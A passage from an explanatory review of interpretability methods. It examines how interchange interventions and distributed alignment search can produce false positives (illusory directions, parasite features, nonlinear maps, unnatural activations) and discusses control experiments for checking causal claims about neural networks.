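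They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the information, so some direction in its activations will change with the variable. Its output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one the later component uses. Neither fact requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

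In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts in GPT2-XL, for instance making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Intervening on directions that DAS found in MLP layers made the false answer much more likely, but the effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part or swapped the whole MLP. They relate this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's output matrix. Earlier researchers had found that ROME edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. Being able to change a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores it.

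### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as a real part of how networks distribute information, and think interpretability methods should find them.

Part of their argument is that the check for illusions rejects good explanations. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a small network whose hidden activations are (x, 0, x) for an input x, and whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The neuron $h_3$ carries x to the output, so it should count as a faithful representation. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part:

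$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

Adding any multiple of (0, −0.4, 0.8) to the hidden state leaves the output unchanged. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping $h_3$ gives the correct output, 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the part of the $h_3$ direction that remains after removing this component, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so by that standard $h_3$ would also be an illusion.

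Their calculation leaves the remaining part with a length of about 0.45. One normally rescales a direction to length 1 before swapping it, which makes the output 5, so $h_3$ passes. (They state in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but it weakens it.) But the illusory direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, and that direction is all that remains of either candidate. So the check can't tell the faithful direction from the illusory one here, although for a different reason from the one in the reply.

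The check does work in the example with z and d, because c is outside the site. Removing the disconnected part leaves d alone, and swapping d does nothing. The result therefore depends on where the researcher draws the site's boundary, which leads to a deeper objection. One can rewrite that network's output as

$$c + 2d = c + (z + d) - (z - d)$$

On ordinary inputs, each of the three terms equals Z. In this description, the site holds two copies of Z, one added and one subtracted, and the swap replaces only the added copy. Wu and colleagues make the same point about the small network, which they compare to computing x as x − x + x. They see no reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

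They add that a network's activations generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation can therefore overlap with those directions, and even ordinary swaps of neurons will often involve them.

Makelov and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network, and that an MLP could contain two representations that cancel out. They consider this unlikely in a language model because the effect persists when the MLP's weights are random, strong representations that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and it would be surprising if every MLP along the path took part in the task. They also argue that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so explanations that freely mix their activations are worse. These arguments seem persuasive for an MLP with random weights, which can't have learned to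 represent anything, but they are weaker for a trained MLP, where cancellation is at least possible.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, but swapping the directions found in MLP layers gave the expected answer at most 4.2% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and point out that they reached about 85% in their own study of Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the model's preference, because three components that each remove half of that preference would together reverse the answer.

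Wu and colleagues are right under exact matching. An S of 0.042 is a clear failure, so this experiment isn't a case where a false claim passes both tests. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a broader version of the problem. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with a direction that steers the output, although the network doesn't connect the two. The distinguishing direction may have a real use elsewhere in the network, unlike z, and the steering direction may vary on ordinary inputs, unlike d.

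They used swaps that are slightly more flexible than those in ordinary DAS. For a single dimension, a swap with any invertible linear map has the form

$$h(b) + \big[r \cdot (h(s) - h(b))\big]\, w$$

The swap measures the difference between the two inputs along r and adds it along w. DAS uses rotations, which force r and w to be the same direction. A general linear map lets them differ, so the swap can measure along one direction and make a change along another, scaled by whatever amount produces the expected output.

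Suppose inputs with different values of Z differ by at least 2 along the distinguishing direction, and inputs with the same value differ by at most 0.2. Along the steering direction, every input lies within 0.5 of zero, and the output changes only if the state moves past 1 or −1. Suppose also that the swap adds the difference measured along the distinguishing direction to the state's position along the steering direction. For a sensitivity pair, the swap moves the state by at least 2, so it ends at least 1.5 from zero. For an invariance pair, the swap moves the state by at most 0.2, so it ends within 0.7 of zero. The output therefore changes for every sensitivity pair and for no invariance pair, which gives both tests a score of 1.

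Sutter and colleagues prove the general result. Let 2δ be the smallest difference between inputs with different values of Z, and ε the largest difference between inputs with the same value, both along the distinguishing direction. Let m be a movement along the steering direction that is always large enough to change the output, and g one that is always too small. If the two directions are at right angles, a swap that multiplies the difference by λ passes every pair when

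$$\frac{m}{2\delta} < \lambda < \frac{g}{\varepsilon}$$

The left-hand inequality ensures that the claim passes the sensitivity test on its pairs, and the right-hand one does the same for the invariance test. A false claim can therefore pass both tests if inputs with the same Z are close enough together. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, but the inputs must be much farther apart because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

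#### Gender and verb number

Sutter and colleagues tested a plainly false causal model, in which the gender of a singular subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this model, "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". They trained swaps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs, measuring how much each swap raised the odds of the predicted verb form.

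Swaps raised these odds considerably in all three models tested. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map scored 2.83, about a 17-fold increase in the odds, while a rotation scored 2.03. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well as the more flexible map (2.53 and 2.46, respectively), so ordinary DAS can have this problem too. Even a 17-fold increase doesn't guarantee that "are" becomes the most likely verb, so these scores aren't values of S.

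The training set included pairs of subjects with the same gender, on which the swap was supposed to leave the odds unchanged. These are invariance pairs in one sense, but a proper invariance test would use the causal model's label. If the base and source subjects are both feminine, that label is plural, but the language model gives the singular a higher probability for both, and a swap that has no effect does not change this. Even swapping a feminine-subject input with itself would fail the test, so the invariance score I would be about 0.5 if half of the base subjects were feminine.

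Invariance pairs can therefore show that this claim is false, but only because the causal model is already wrong on ordinary inputs. The usual filter would also reveal the error, since it would discard every sentence with a feminine subject.

#### The carry in two-digit addition

The other main experiment is more worrying because the causal model is plausible and gives the right sums. Llama-3.1-8B answers 99.1% of the two-digit additions correctly, but *MIB* had failed to find its carry using rotations. Sutter and colleagues added a linear map on just two dimensions to the rotation, and swapped one of those dimensions. After training on 34,400 pairs, they found swaps that controlled the carry well, most effectively at layer 20. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

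They then trained the same kind of swap on deliberately wrong causal models, in which changing the carry changes the answer by some other number n from 1 to 9. If n is 7, the label in the example is 84 instead of 81. Each of these swaps could reach at least 96.6% accuracy.

The label in all of these causal models is

$$y^{*}(b,s) = \mathcal{C}(b) + n\,\big(Z(s) - Z(b)\big)$$

where Z is the carry and $\mathcal{C}(b)$ is the ordinary sum. On an invariance pair the second term is zero, so the label is the same whatever n is. No invariance pair can separate the right causal model from the nine wrong ones. Sensitivity pairs give different labels for each n, but the learned swaps match whichever labels the researcher trains them on.

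Sutter and colleagues don't say how many of their 1,000 test pairs left the carry unchanged. If half did, an accuracy of 96.6% would mean that S and I were both at least 0.93. If none did, the result doesn't directly measure I. Even then, invariance pairs probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because inputs with the same carry lie close together in the two dimensions that the map uses.

To examine the swap for n = 10, they moved inputs to many points in those two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. The ordinary inputs all lay in a region where the answer did not change. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. In a comparison with subject-verb agreement, where the model does use whether the subject is singular or plural, inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

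Erasing the two learned dimensions reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The learned dimensions may matter slightly more than random ones, but the model doesn't depend on them to do addition.

These results show that the swap is flexible enough to support false claims. They don't prove that the claim about the carry is false, and Sutter and colleagues allow that the model may represent the carry nonlinearly. Their definition also relies on the two directions being "causally independent", which they admit is hard to define for a neural network.

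#### Topic and sentiment

In a smaller experiment, invariance pairs partly exposed a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues trained a swap in Llama-3.1-8B so that the topic of a review controlled its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. In half of the pairs, both reviews had the same topic. On new reviews, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the predicted sentiment by about 37, but swaps within a topic also changed the odds, by a factor of about 4.4. A test that counts only changed answers could miss a shift of that size, so it is worth measuring changes in the odds on invariance pairs as well.

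### Nonlinear maps

Linear maps can produce false passes, and nonlinear maps can produce far more. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any neural network and any algorithm there is a map that aligns the two.

Suppose every input produces a different state at some layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then assign each state both a value of Z and the identity of its input. Swapping the value of Z within an invariance pair changes nothing. Swapping it within a sensitivity pair produces a combination that no actual input has, such as input 5 with the value of Z from input 8. The map can send this combination to any unused state, so the researcher can pick one that the later layers happen to turn into the counterfactual label.

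The argument needs four assumptions.

- The layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- There must be enough unused states that lead to each possible output.
- The network must give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, since swapping an input with itself has no effect.
- Nothing may limit how complicated the map can be.

Under these conditions S and I are both 1 on all pairs, but this is because the map is a lookup table that records which state produces each desired output. The map would work equally well for an algorithm that the network has never used.

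Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Testing on new inputs helps against a pure lookup table, which has no entries for them, but not against a map that has learned a general rule for finding states with the right outputs.

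### Activations that no input produces

In the example with z and d, ordinary inputs produce the states (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but the swap produces (0, 1) or (0, −1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create unnatural activations like these. It compares natural activations with those altered by three methods: adding average differences between groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, even where the model's behaviour matched the prediction.

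Such changes are sometimes harmless. A swap may move the state in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or it may combine two values that never occur together but that the network still handles correctly. Grant and colleagues call a change pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or if it alters behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. They also point out that whether a change is harmful can depend on what the researcher claims.

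A correct swap sometimes has to create an unnatural state. In the adder, take 1 + 0 as the base and 1 + 1 as the source. The base has a sum bit $S_0$ of 1, and the swap gives it a carry $C_1$ of 1, so the lowest column would have to add up to 3, which is impossible for two bits. A third of all sensitivity pairs for $C_1$ create this combination. A network that stored the carry perfectly could still fail on them, because its training didn't determine what it should do in that state. The high scores that Chang and colleagues report for DAS suggest that their adder handles this combination correctly, but other networks may not.

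One check is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones, and compare the scores for pairs that stay close with the scores for pairs that don't. Grant and colleagues go further and train the swap to keep activations close to natural ones in the directions that affect behaviour. In synthetic tasks, this improved the swap's accuracy on new kinds of input. They present it as a first step.

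A swap can be unfaithful even when the resulting activations look natural. The steering direction in a parasite feature can vary on ordinary inputs, so the swap may put the network in a state that is common on other inputs but doesn't occur on this one.

### Control experiments for learned swaps

Comparing a learned swap with a whole-state swap at the same site reveals the wrong verdict for both the site with z and d and the MLP in GPT-2, because in each case the learned swap has an effect that the whole-state swap doesn't. The comparison is less useful in the residual stream near the output, where a whole-state swap replaces the answer along with everything else. It also can't rule out that the site contains two real representations whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because all of a position's information has to pass through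 it, but Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features there.

A researcher can also erase the site and check whether the network's accuracy falls, as Sutter and colleagues did for addition. If it does, something at the site matters, though not necessarily Z. If it doesn't, the site may be unused, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much a method can achieve without any learned structure. DAS can find apparently successful swaps in untrained networks that are wide enough, and the random-weight MLP shows the same problem within a trained model. A high score on the untrained network is a warning, but a low score is only mildly reassuring, because a parasite feature needs one direction that distinguishes inputs and one that steers outputs, and training creates many of both.

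A better control for this problem is to train swaps for false causal models, because this leaves the trained network unchanged. The false models should give the right answers on ordinary inputs and be as complex as the model under test, as in the addition experiment. If they score as well as the real hypothesis, its score is weak evidence. If they score much worse, the method can't fit just any model, although the researcher may have picked false models that were unusually hard to fit.

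Testing on new inputs can expose a distinguishing direction that only happened to correlate with Z in the training data. But it did not rule out the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates, or the swap from topic to sentiment, which still worked on new words. New inputs also can't separate z from c if both follow Z on all of them, much as no choice of pairs can separate variables that always coincide.

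### Copies and variables spread over several sites

If a network stores the carry in three places and follows the majority, swapping any one copy gives an S of 0, as explained earlier. Swapping any two copies together gives an S and an I of 1. The remedy is to swap several sites at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With one candidate site in each of 26 layers, there are 325 pairs and 2,600 sets of three.

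Some copies are also hard to find because they are normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components can contribute only after an intervention changes another component. A search based on ordinary activity would miss them, and swapping all the active copies might still not change the answer.

A joint swap can also create false passes. In the network with z and d, swapping c together with the whole unused site scores 1 on both tests. Leaving out each site in turn shows that only c is needed. But the same procedure would make each of the three copies of the carry look unnecessary, because swapping the other two is always enough. Researchers therefore also have to try leaving out several sites at once.

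A variable can also be spread over sites that each hold only part of it. For example, the adder could store the total of its lowest column as the sum bit at one site and the carry at another. Swapping either site alone fails most sensitivity pairs for the total, but swapping both gives an S of 1.

Sometimes several sites each contribute part of the model's preference for an answer. Swapping only one of them may then give an S of 0, even if swapping them all together reverses the preference. Reporting the change in logits would show that each site contributes. But that measure also gives 46.7% for the unused direction in GPT-2's MLP, so a partial effect needs the same controls as a full one.

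### Nonlinear codes

A linear swap can fail because the network combines variables in a nonlinear way. Suppose two neurons, u and v, are each −1 or +1, and the network uses u as one variable and the product uv as another. The claim concerns the product, so Z = uv. Swapping v alone gives

$$u(b)\,v(s) = u(b)\,u(s)\,Z(s)$$

This equals Z(s) only if u is the same in both inputs. If all four combinations are equally common, S and I are both 0.5. Swapping both neurons always gives the right value of Z but often changes u, which should have stayed the same. No linear swap gives the right result on every pair, although the site contains both variables.

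A nonlinear map that replaces the pair (u, v) with (u, uv) solves the problem, because swapping the second value then changes Z without affecting u. But if any nonlinear map were allowed, every network would again fit every algorithm. Specifying a code before the test, as in this example, is safer than letting a flexible map learn one. The researcher may guess the wrong code, though, so a failed test still doesn't show that the variable is absent.

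### A slightly wrong causal model

The site may hold a variable slightly different from the one the researcher has in mind. Suppose prices are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common, and the claim is that a site records whether the price is above 5. It actually records whether the price is 5 or more. If changing the variable always changes the answer, the swap gives the wrong output exactly when the source price is 5, so S and I are both 0.9.

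Someone who required 0.95 on each test would reject the site, although the causal model needs only a small correction. Scores of 0.9 could also come from a site that held the right variable but worked unreliably. Sorting the errors by source value distinguishes the two cases, because here every error involves a price of 5.

According to this causal model, the network also gives the wrong answer on ordinary inputs with a price of 5. If the researcher applies the usual filter and discards those inputs, both scores rise to 1 and the mistaken threshold passes both tests. A researcher who uses the errors to find a better causal model should test it on new pairs, since it was fitted to the old ones.
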